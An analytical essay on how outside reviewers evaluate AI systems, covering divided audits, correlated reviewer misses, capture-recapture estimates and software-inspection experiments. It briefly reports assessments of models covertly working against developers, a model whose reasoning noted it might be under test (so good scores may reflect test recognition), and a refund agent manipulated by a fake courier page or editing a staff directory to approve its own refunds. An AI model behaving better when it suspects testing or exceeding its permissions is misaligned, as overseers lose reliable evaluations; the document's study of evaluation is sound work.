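- The auditor checks the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service well and its stored weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

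A single reviewer could make all four mistakes by looking at one model and stopping there, so these are arguments against narrow scope more than against specialists. Widening the scope, however, makes evaluation harder and more expensive. Anka Reuel, first author of the survey of social-impact evaluations, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variance. Brundage and colleagues estimate very loosely that an audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000, while one that also looks at the company's practices more broadly costs $1 million or more. Even so, a rough answer about the refund agent on the live payment system may be more useful than a precise one about a test copy.

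Dividing the work can also weaken responsibility, because each party can treat a failure as someone else's fault. In a 2023 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, developers would evaluate their models' capabilities, companies that build applications would take most of the responsibility for risks in use, such as misuse, and outsiders would evaluate the wider effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that this could be seen as an attempt to free developers from the consequences of misuse. That may be uncharitable, because the company that builds an application often knows more about its users than the developer does, but the developer would still be responsible for much less.

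The obvious remedy is to make someone responsible for the whole evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would give this responsibility to a lead auditor, and they cite evidence that results in financial auditing improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They concede that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A signature makes it clear who is to blame, but individual reviewers may still try less hard because they know others are checking.

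The objection about access is more serious in practice. The developer has great influence over which outsider sees what, and it may be the only party with the full picture. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported how OpenAI had divided the first stage of a new programme of outside assessments:

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
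| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training miss |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI promises these assessors deep access, including source code, training data and discussions with its staff, and says it wants "diverse expertise and approaches". That would be much better than three days with a near-final model. But all four assignments concern how models behave and how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors them, and none, as ITPro describes them, covers how the company's leaders weigh the findings when they decide on a release.

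A sole auditor would also depend on the developer for access, so this objection doesn't really favour a single reviewer. Developers also leave outsiders some freedom. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, independent labs apply their own methods to assess a particular capability. The developer therefore mostly influences what is assessed and the terms of access.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards provide. Shlegeris describes a possible drawback of this approach. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable. But if the assessor makes its best guess instead,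 a company that performs worse than expected is better off saying nothing.

Several partial checks can also look like one complete check, even when no one is being dishonest. This adds to Bogen's worry about exercises that look rigorous but miss the real risks. The EU's AI Office was a listed participant in the joint exercise of February 2025, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records no tests run by the office. In the next exercise, in July 2025, the office ran cyber evaluations itself, but the lists of participants alone wouldn't show this difference.

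Reviewers can reduce this problem by stating what they left out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that everyone who releases a benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list each exclusion and the reason for it, including denied access. This takes little effort, but reviewers can only list the exclusions they know about. To address the others, the *Translational Note* recommends also measuring how quickly evaluators discover kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued.

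Inconsistent terminology is another problem. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues complained that AI evaluators had no shared definitions or reporting standards. Two years later, the Forum acknowledged that other industries already had established terms for testing, such as "verification" and "validation", but left matching its own terms to them for a later publication. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in writing their paper that someone else had already used "AI Assurance Level", the name of their central scheme, with a very different meaning.

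A shared glossary would clear up some of the confusion over words. But specialists' vocabulary comes with their methods, and the Forum values outsiders from cybersecurity and safety engineering because their ways of measuring can reveal failures that the usual AI evaluations miss. Keeping that variety of methods may mean accepting some confusion.

### Too many reviewers on some risks

Even competent and honest reviewers can concentrate on some risks and neglect others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that a growing number of evaluators would duplicate each other's work while experts were scarce. They wrote that it would be a poor use of effort if half of the organisations worked on deception and none worked on concentration of power or on models' ability to plan over long periods.

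Their own list of evaluators came close to this. Three of the six organisations listed deception or deceptive alignment among their subjects, and none listed concentration of power or long-horizon planning, although two also listed an unspecified "other". Three years later, Astra's coverage map shows a similar pattern, with three sets of tests for deception and no outside tests for emotional dependence. The number of organisations is a crude measure of effort, and deception may deserve the attention, but this distribution could also have arisen without anyone comparing the risks.

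Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested some reasons for the imbalance. Evaluators may prefer risks where they can make quick progress, because others reward this, and a developer's own network of volunteer testers can draw people towards that company. They proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators to ensure that at least one organisation worked on each important risk. They also wanted coordinated replication of results, because the science was young.

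One weakness of central allocation is that if the consortium overlooked a risk, many of its members might overlook it too. Developers would also take part in the consortium's decisions. Without a coordinator, an unusual group can at least pursue a hazard that nobody assigned to it.

### Middle positions

Brundage and colleagues accept specialists but want one lead auditor to coordinate them. A large professional services firm might work with specialised AI assessment organisations through subcontracts or a consortium. If the developer hires penetration testers separately, the lead auditor should still see their findings. Otherwise, everyone might miss a gap between ordinary security risks, such as theft, and risks particular to AI, such as tampering with training data.

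This arrangement also makes it easier to use experts with conflicts of interest. A recent employee of an AI company might do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor even if it would be inappropriate for them to lead the audit. But the lead auditor becomes a single point of failure. They have to know enough about biology, security and organisations to notice what the specialists have missed, so the shortage of expertise that justified dividing the work is still a problem.

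The Frontier Model Forum instead treats outside assessment as a complement to the developer's internal work, because internal teams know their systems best. It distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own assessment. An outsider might repeat a test whose result was close to a danger threshold, review whether the test measures the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the evidence to the decision.
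- **Robustness** work examines a safety claim with methods the developer didn't use. This includes attacks on the safeguards and open-ended studies that the assessor designs.
- **Supplementation** adds expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company, or outsiders might provide extra capacity during a busy period.

Only the first two functions are mainly about examining the developer's claims, so "a third party took part" can mean quite different things. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that a model near one might also benefit from robustness work.

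Under this approach, the developer still combines the evidence and makes the decision, which is unsurprising because the Forum represents AI developers. An outside reviewer who traces the developer's reasoning comes closest to judging the whole independently, but still works from the developer's documents. The Forum's report also does not cover wider auditing or legal compliance, so the shop that rents a model for its refund agent would need another source of assurance about the company behind the model.

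### Questions of fact

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that argument alone can't settle:

- How many serious hazards lie within one speciality, and how many arise only from a combination? If combinations are rare, separate reports may be enough.
- Do reviewers from different fields miss different things? If they share the same blind spots, adding another specialist achieves much less than the number of reviewers suggests.
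- Do people review less carefully when they know that someone else will also check?
- Can a lead assessor spot a dangerous combination by reading specialists' reports, or does that take access to the underlying evidence? Shlegeris's case for separate organisations is much stronger if reports are enough.
- When developers can choose among many evaluators, do they choose the most rigorous or the most lenient?

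## When does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

Two reviewers who each miss one hazard in ten will together miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) only if their misses are independent, meaning that what one reviewer missed gives no clue to what the other will miss. Software engineers assumed the same kind of independence when they had several teams write the same program to make systems more reliable. In the 1980s, researchers found that this assumption was wrong and worked out why. Most of their reasoning also applies to reviewers.

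### An experiment with 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams separately each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. The Airbus A310 used a form of this, with two programs controlling its slats and flaps. People are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

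Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

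The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases, or just under 1%. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight versions failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

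A shared background doesn't seem to explain the shared failures either, because versions from both universities failed together. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is mathematically true but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

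*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that groups of three software versions, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

Knight and Leveson used small programs and a single problem, and they did not know whether their result would extend to other programs. Looking for hazards in an AI system also differs from writing a program. But the mathematical explanation for the shared failures depends very little on anything specific to software.

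### Why similar reviewers miss the same hazards

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gave this explanation a year earlier. Applied to reviewers, it starts with a large pool of similar people, such as threat reviewers with similar training. For each hazard x, let θ(x) be the share of the pool who would miss it. A hazard with θ = 0.1 is easy to find, and one with θ = 0.9 is hard.

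1. Pick one reviewer and one hazard at random. The chance that the reviewer misses the hazard is the average of θ over all hazards, written E[θ].
2. Now pick two reviewers who work separately. For one particular hazard x, each misses it with probability θ(x), so both miss it with probability θ(x)².
3. For a hazard picked at random, the chance that both miss it is the average of these squares, E[θ²].
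4. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between hazards. By definition, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging this gives the result:

P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that simple multiplication gives. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to find. Real hazards surely differ in difficulty, so two reviewers of the same kind will both miss a hazard more often than that product.

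Suppose half the hazards are easy to catch and half are hard, and each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing each easy one and a 90% chance of missing each hard one. Each reviewer then misses 50% of the hazards on average. Multiplying the two averages gives 25% for hazards missed by both, but the true figure is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 41%. A hazard the first reviewer missed is probably a hard one, so the second has an 82% chance (0.41/0.5) of missing it too.

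The reviewers in this calculation never influence each other. Forbidding two reviewers to talk is sensible, but it doesn't make their misses independent. AI models acting as reviewers could have the same problem if the same cases are hard for them.

A second reviewer can add especially little when the first is already good and the remaining misses are concentrated in a few hard cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of cases, all within an unusual 1% of cases. Two such programs would both fail on 0.37% of cases, far more than the 0.003% or so found by multiplying their individual failure rates, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. Similarly, a threat reviewer who already catches all the familiar attacks may gain little from a colleague with the same training.

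The same mathematics applies to the risk that a developer captures all three of its reviewers. If it has an independent 10% chance with each, the risk is 0.1%. But suppose the chance with each is 5% for nine releases in ten and 55% for the rest, when a great deal of money is at stake. The average chance is still 10%, yet the risk of capturing all three is now about 1.7%.

### Why a different lens can help

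Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods. For reviewers, let θA(x) be the chance that a reviewer of kind A misses hazard x, and θB(x) the chance that a reviewer of kind B misses it. Both miss that hazard with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over all hazards is E[θAθB]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

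P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if hazards that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. When A and B are the same kind of reviewer, the covariance equals the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result again.

In an invented example, an AI system has 90 hazards, 30 in each of the governance, threat and behaviour lenses. Each specialist misses 20% of the hazards in their own lens and 80% of those in the other two, or 60% overall. A threat reviewer and a behaviour reviewer both miss 16% of the hazards in each of their own lenses (0.2 × 0.8) and 64% of the governance hazards (0.8 × 0.8). Together they miss 32% of all hazards, slightly better than the 36% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.6 × 0.6), because their miss rates have a covariance of −0.04 across the three lenses.

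The table compares this pair with three others. A generalist here is someone who misses 50% of the hazards in every lens.

| Pair of reviewers | Each misses | Both miss, by multiplication | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists, all hazards equally hard | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Two generalists, half the hazards easy and half hard | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| Two threat reviewers | 60% | 36% | 44% |
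| A threat reviewer and a behaviour reviewer | 60% | 36% | 32% |

A generalist working alone misses fewer hazards than a specialist working alone. But if some hazards are hard for every generalist to catch, a threat specialist and a behaviour specialist together miss fewer than two generalists do.

Different job titles don't guarantee this benefit. Threat and behaviour reviewers who learned from the same benchmarks and read the same transcripts may find the same hazards hard to detect. Littlewood and colleagues write that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real software project, but they think it reasonable to believe that two methods will always differ somewhat in what they make difficult.

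Any difference between reviewers helps to some extent. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of a pair of A reviewers and a pair of B reviewers. It can still do worse than two A reviewers if B is much weaker. Two reviewers who are both weaker than A can also outperform two A reviewers if their strengths complement each other. Someone choosing a review team therefore needs to consider both how good each candidate is and what each tends to miss.

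Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the places evenly over the available methods. With five reviewers and three lenses, that means assigning two reviewers to each of two lenses and one to the third, rather than three to one lens and one to each of the others.

Engineers can deliberately have teams use different programming languages or testing methods so that they don't all miss the same faults. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar proposal for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, the paper recommends that both insiders and outsiders challenge the argument with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Someone trying to refute a claim may notice things that someone trying to support it would overlook. This probably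 works less well if the challenger has the same training as the developer and sees only the documents the developer selected.

### Three specialists or three generalists?

Adding 10 interaction hazards, which arise only when facts from different lenses combine, brings the total to 100. For example, the refund agent can approve its own refunds by editing the staff directory. Suppose each specialist catches 10% of the interaction hazards and each generalist catches 30%, because the generalist sees more of the system.

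All three specialists miss a single-lens hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, where 0.2 is the miss rate of the specialist for that lens and 0.8 is the miss rate of each of the others. Together they therefore find 87.2% of the 90 single-lens hazards, or about 78.5. All three miss an interaction hazard with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so they find about 2.7 of the 10 interaction hazards. They find about 81 hazards in total.

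If the generalists' misses are independent, they find 90 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 78.8 single-lens hazards and 10 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 6.6 interaction hazards, or about 85 in total. But if each generalist catches 90% of an easy half of the single-lens hazards and 10% of a hard half, together they find nearly all of the easy 45 but only about 12 of the hard 45, and their total falls to about 64.

| Team | Single-lens hazards found (of 90) | Interaction hazards found (of 10) | Total |
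|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist for each lens | 78.5 | 2.7 | 81 |
| Three generalists, hazards equally hard | 78.8 | 6.6 | 85 |
| Three generalists, half easy and half hard | 57.2 | 6.6 | 64 |
| Three threat specialists | 59.0 | 2.7 | 62 |

The catch rates are invented, so the table can't show which team is better in practice. Experiments with human review teams can provide real rates. The example still shows which facts matter most.

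In the first comparison, the generalists find about four more hazards than the specialists, almost entirely because they catch more interaction hazards. If 30 of the 100 hazards were interaction hazards, the specialists would find about 69 and the generalists about 81. If interaction hazards were very rare, the two teams would find almost the same number.

The fall from 85 to 64 comes entirely from some hazards being harder to find than others. Each generalist finds 48 hazards on average in both cases, so the difference can't be seen from those counts without also comparing which hazards each reviewer missed.

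The specialists' total is also slightly too high, because some hazards within a lens will be harder than others for everyone. Suppose half the hazards in each lens are easier, and the lens's specialist catches 95% of them while each outsider catches 35%. For the harder half, the rates are 65% and 5%. The averages are still 80% and 20%, but the team's total falls from 81 to about 78. The specialists lose less than the generalists because difficulty varies less in this version of the example.

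How much a fourth reviewer adds depends on who is already on the team. Adding a generalist to the three specialists would raise their total from 81 to about 89, if what the generalist finds hard is unrelated to what the specialists find hard. Adding a generalist to the team of three generalists would raise its total only from 64 to about 68.

These totals assume that the team acts on any hazard that at least one reviewer reports. If at least two of the three had to report it, the specialists' total would fall to about 27 and the generalists' to about 47. A specialist is often the only person on the team who can see a particular hazard, so a majority vote would discard most of what specialists find. Acting on every report also means acting on some false alarms, which this example ignores. The example also counts every hazard equally, although missing one way to take over the payment system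 could matter more than missing twenty badly worded emails.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

In a real review, nobody knows how many hazards there are. However, two reviewers can sometimes estimate the total by comparing what they found, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see what share of the second catch is marked.

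Suppose the first reviewer finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found a share m/n₁ of the hazards on the first reviewer's list. If those hazards are typical, the second reviewer has found about the same share of all N hazards, so n₂/N ≈ m/n₁. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If the reviewers find 20 and 15 hazards and have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unfound. The estimate is rough, since it would be 37.5 with 8 in common and 25 with 12.

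Now suppose the 20 and 15 findings come from a threat reviewer and a governance reviewer who have only 2 in common. The formula gives 150. The reviewers share few findings simply because they were looking for different things, so this number is meaningless. A biologist would make the same mistake by marking fish at one end of a lake and then catching fish at the other end, where few of the marked fish ever go.

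Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. Two generalists facing the 90 single-lens hazards, half easy and half hard, would find about 45 each, with about 37 in common. Together they would have found 53. The formula estimates a total of about 55, so they would conclude that about two remain, when the true number is 37. This error is more dangerous because it could lead the developer to stop looking.

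The estimate also depends on which findings count as the same. A threat reviewer may report that a false courier page can redirect a refund, while a behaviour reviewer reports that the agent follows instructions from strangers. If these count as one hazard, the overlap in the example above could be 3 instead of 2, and the estimate would fall from 150 to 100. The reviewers should agree on when two findings count as one hazard before they compare their lists.

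If reviewers divide the hazards so that they never examine the same ones, m is zero and the formula gives no answer. They may find more hazards than an overlapping team would, but some deliberate overlap is needed to estimate how many they missed. For example, two threat reviewers could separately examine the refund agent's payment functions and then compare their findings. The estimate would apply only to those functions, and the developer should treat it as a minimum. It would probably be too low because the two reviewers are likely to miss the same hazards.

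Another option is to plant known flaws in a test copy of the system and see which ones each reviewer finds. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, a similar calculation suggests about 40 real flaws in total. The results would also show which flaws each kind of reviewer tends to miss. But the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones, which would again make the estimate too low.

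### When two favourable reviews share an assumption

When neither reviewer finds a problem, the developer has two separate reasons to believe that the system is safe. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses probability theory to study how much confidence the second leg adds.

In the example, the claim is that a safety system will fail fewer than once in 1,000 times when it is needed. The first leg is a long series of tests without a failure. The second is formal verification, which uses logic to check that the program meets its written specification.

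The testing leg is useful only if the oracle, the method of judging test results, is correct, and the verification leg only if the specification is correct. These assumptions are likely to be linked, because an engineer who relies on a wrong specification may also judge the test results wrongly.

Littlewood and Wright calculated how confident an expert should be after both legs succeed, given the expert's initial beliefs about the system and the two assumptions. In one case, each leg alone leaves the expert with 12% doubt about the claim. Both legs together leave 4.5%, which is considerably lower, but still above the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

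The second leg adds very little under other beliefs. When the expert thinks each assumption is 80% likely to be correct but the doubts are linked, adding the verification to the tests reduces doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%. When the expert thinks each assumption is only 40% likely to be correct, doubt falls from 20% to 19%.

The second leg can even lower confidence. In one example, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, while 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the expert's confidence is only 96.7%, so someone who already has the test results becomes less confident after learning that verification also succeeded.

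Successful verification makes the expert suspect the specification, because the expert believes that a program has less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct specification, and Littlewood and Wright assume that any program would pass against an incorrect one. The expert also believes that an incorrect specification usually comes with an incorrect oracle, so the test results become less convincing too. The probability that both the specification and the oracle are wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

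Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and they concede that some of the numbers in this example look unrealistic. Their simplified model and pessimistic assumptions may also exaggerate the effect. The calculation still shows that the value of a second favourable result depends on what else could have produced it.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour tests raise a similar problem. All three organisations that tested it for deception or sabotage had to assume that it behaves in use as it does in tests, although its reasoning sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, more good results from similar tests would add little reassurance. A perfect score might even be a reason to suspect that the model had recognised the tests.

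In other cases, a shared assumption can be much easier to check. Another reviewer could spend weeks on the test copy of the refund agent without learning whether the $200 limit works on the live system. Trying to refund $201 on the live system would show this in a few minutes.

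## Do reviewers with different briefs find more in practice?

The comparison between three specialists and three generalists used invented catch rates. Software engineers have measured real catch rates with requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. Several people separately read the same document and list its defects, such as two rules that contradict each other. The researchers know most of the defects in advance because they planted them.

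These experiments vary the reader's brief, meaning the instructions about what to look for and how. Comparing a team of specialists with a single generalist would mix the effect of the brief with two effects of team size. Three specialists would find more than one generalist would, even if they all did the same job, because there are more of them. Each might also work less carefully, knowing that someone else is checking.

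### Does a narrower brief help the person who has it?

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading requirements documents for defects, in two runs with 24 participants each. Some participants read without guidance, some used a checklist, and the others each followed a procedure for finding one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types or missing information. The documents described a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control.

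Readers with a procedure did about 35% better than the rest. They found more of the defects that their procedure targeted, and about as many of the others. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers with no guidance. If this held generally, it would be a strong argument for specialists, because a narrow brief would improve a reviewer's work in one area without making it worse elsewhere.

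Later experiments gave mixed results. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, summarise four attempts to test the same idea on the same documents:

| Place | Participants | Did the procedures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent Technologies, US | 18 professional developers | Yes |
| Bari, Italy | 30 at a university | No |
| Linköping, Sweden | 24 at a university | No |
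| Strathclyde, Scotland | 50 at a university | Only with the cruise control document |

Porter and Votta ran the Lucent trial reported in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* themselves, so both clear successes came from people who had developed the method. A meta-analysis cited by Regnell and colleagues found that the effects varied too much between experiments to treat as one result. It offered two possible explanations, that the American participants knew the documents' notation better and that they were more used to cruise control. The data weren't enough to test either, and the second fits poorly with the Strathclyde results, where the procedures helped only with the cruise control document.

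In a related method, perspective-based reading, each reader reviews the document as someone who will later use it. The reader acting as tester writes tests for each requirement, the designer sketches a design, and the user drafts a manual. These tasks make readers notice defects, such as a requirement that doesn't let the tester work out what result a correct program should give.

Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with professional developers at a NASA centre, 12 in November 1994 and 14 in June 1995. On a Monday, the developers read two documents in their usual way, using a list of known concerns. On the Wednesday, they learned one perspective and used it to read two more. Each time, one document described an everyday system (a cash machine or a parking garage) and the other came from NASA's work on flight dynamics. For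 half of the developers, the documents were swapped between the two days, so that an easy document couldn't favour one method.

These are the average percentages of planted defects that they found. The researchers formed the teams on paper afterwards by combining three readers' lists.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, with a perspective | Team of three, usual method | Team of three, one per perspective |
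|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| 1994, NASA systems | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| 1995, NASA systems | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

For single readers, only the 1995 improvement on everyday systems was statistically significant. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be partly due to practice, because everyone used the usual method first and the new one two days later. They considered a control group that would never learn the new method, but decided it would be unfair to volunteers who expected some training in return for their time.

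Experience in the assigned role made little difference. For example, developers who had worked as testers for many years did not find more defects from the tester's perspective than those who had done so for few. Some experienced developers seem to have ignored the new brief, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." In a later university experiment with 66 participants, the perspectives helped people with low or medium experience but not those with high experience. The perspectives also lowered the number of defects found per hour.

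More detailed instructions may not help either. In a Trondheim study of 48 participants, those given a more prescriptive version of the method took longer, reported fewer possible defects and had no better detection rate. Overall, a narrower brief can help a reader, especially an inexperienced one, but it usually takes more time, and an expert may stop following it without saying so.

### Does the team gain more than its members do?

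Giving reviewers different briefs is worthwhile only if they then miss different things. Otherwise, the obvious choice is to give everyone the brief that most improves individual performance.

Basili and colleagues tested whether the teams they had formed on paper had improved by more than chance would explain. If the perspectives made no difference, which group each developer was in shouldn't matter. So they reassigned the developers between the two groups in every possible way and recalculated the teams' advantage each time. For everyday systems in 1995, the real grouping gave the second-largest advantage out of 3,003. For NASA systems it ranked 67th out of 1,716, which is also unlikely to be luck. The 1994 results were weaker (61st and 401st out of 924).

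However, the teams could have improved just because each member read better. The table allows a rough check. On everyday systems in 1995, a reader using the usual method missed 75.4% of the defects, so if three readers' misses were independent, all three would miss about 43% (0.754³). The teams missed 51.8%, or 1.21 times as many. With perspectives, the expected figure was 31% and the actual figure 37.6%, or 1.20 times as many. The misses were therefore about as correlated when the readers had different perspectives as when they didn't. For everyday systems in 1994, the ratio was 1.11 with both methods.

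For NASA systems in 1995, the ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.27, which would be consistent with readers complementing each other a little. But on one of those NASA documents, 8 of the 15 defects were each found by developers from all three perspectives, compared with 5 of 29 in the cash machine document. Basili and colleagues took this as a sign that the perspectives overlapped more on NASA documents and needed to fit that kind of work better. But readers found far more of the NASA defects overall, so their findings were bound to overlap more.

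Regnell and colleagues directly tested the assumption that people reading as a tester, a designer and a user find different defects. In spring 1998, 30 master's students at Lund University in Sweden read either the cash machine or the parking garage document, with five students per perspective on each. All of them used a perspective, so the experiment did not test whether perspectives are better than the usual method.

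The researchers found no significant difference between students with different perspectives in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. The correlations between pairs of perspectives, based on how many students found each defect, ranged from 0.26 to 0.60, so students with different perspectives tended to find the same defects. If the perspectives had complemented each other, some of the correlations would have been negative.

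The paper also lists which student found which defect, so one can form every possible team of three and take the average:

| Average number of defects found | Parking garage (of 30) | Cash machine (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Three students with the same perspective | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Three students, one per perspective | 14.3 | 15.4 |

Three readers found roughly twice as many defects as one. Giving each of the three a different perspective did not increase the number found for the parking garage, and increased it by less than half a defect for the cash machine.

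The cash machine column leaves out one student because of an apparent error in the paper. One table lists 13 defects for this student, who was in the user group. That is the highest score in the experiment, but the defect-by-defect list shows none for the same student. The researchers' own test for differences between the perspectives on the cash machine document used the incomplete counts. The parking garage data don't have this problem.

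An experiment this small could also miss a real difference. To check this, Regnell and colleagues simulated reviews in which each perspective was better at finding its own third of the defects. Their test reliably detected the difference once the gap exceeded 30 percentage points. At the experiment's average detection rate of 25%, a gap of that size means finding 45% of one's own defects and 15% of the others. But the simulation had ten readers per perspective on each document, and the real experiment had five. The students may therefore have specialised moderately without the test detecting it. It is very unlikely that they differed as much as the invented specialists, who found 80% of the hazards in their own lens and 20% of the rest.

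The two kinds of brief also differ in how directly they tell people what to look for. Porter and colleagues had readers look for a specific class of defect, while the perspectives gave readers a role and left them to find whatever defects it helped them notice. In another university experiment with the same documents, perspectives did better than unguided reading but didn't differ significantly in which of five classes of defect they uncovered. For the refund agent, this suggests that "try to get a payment over $200 through the live system" is probably a better brief than "think like a fraudster", though the mixed results of the more specific procedures make this uncertain.

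### What do more people add?

The second and third readers each added less than the first, as the mathematics of coincident misses predicts. One student found 7 of the 30 parking garage defects on average. Three students together would have found about 16.5 if their misses had been independent, but they found 14.3.

The effect is clearer for all 15 students who read that document. If every defect had been equally hard to find and their misses had been independent, each defect would have had a 2% chance of escaping all of them, so together they would probably have missed one or none, but they missed six. Those readers included designers, testers and users, so changing perspective didn't remove whatever made the six defects hard to see.

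Extra readers also take more time. The students spent about 2.6 hours each on the parking garage document, so one student found 2.7 defects per hour, while a team of three found 1.8 different defects per hour of combined work. The extra time may still be worthwhile if the extra defects are serious. The time a student spent was a poor predictor of how many defects they found. One student found nine defects in 88 minutes, and another found two in the cash machine document in nearly five hours.

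Three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise measured the effect of readers meeting to combine their lists of defects, and none showed a net improvement. The readers discovered some new defects in the meeting but failed to report a similar number that they had already noticed. An assessment team can avoid these losses by collecting everyone's written findings before it meets.

Cancelling the meeting for that reason would be a mistake, though, because the readers in these experiments had all seen the whole document. Reviewers who each know half of an interaction hazard have to exchange facts somehow, and an experiment that counts defects in a shared text can't measure how much that exchange helps.

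### What if each person tries less hard?

The gains from larger teams assume that people work as carefully in a team as they do alone. Basili and colleagues formed their teams by combining the results of people who had read separately, and the Lund teams in the table were formed the same way. No reviewer read a document believing that two colleagues would catch whatever they missed. The results therefore help separate the effect of different briefs from the effect of more reviewers, but they don't measure any loss of effort from working in a team.

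The NASA study had a practical reason for not using real teams. Each participant cost more than $1,000 in working time, and 12 developers would have made only four teams, two for each method. Basili and colleagues wrote that their results should be confirmed with real teams.

The Lund data can still show how large such a loss would have to be to matter. Suppose each member of a mixed team misses a fifth of the parking garage defects they would otherwise find, because they expect the others to find them.

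| Parking garage, 30 defects | Average found |
|---|---|
| One careful student | 7.0 |
| Three careful students, same perspective | 14.3 |
| Three careful students, one per perspective | 14.3 |
| Three students, one per perspective, each overlooking a fifth of their usual findings | 12.4 |

The team would find about two fewer defects, a loss several times larger than the gain from using different perspectives on either document. But it would still find far more than one careful student. Each member would have to miss about 60% of the defects they usually find before the team did no better than that student.

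This calculation assumes that the reviewers skip work at random. But people may skip what is tedious or difficult, and if all three skip the same things, the loss will be greater. For example, each of the three reviewers of the refund agent might reasonably leave the courier's 40-page technical manual to someone else.

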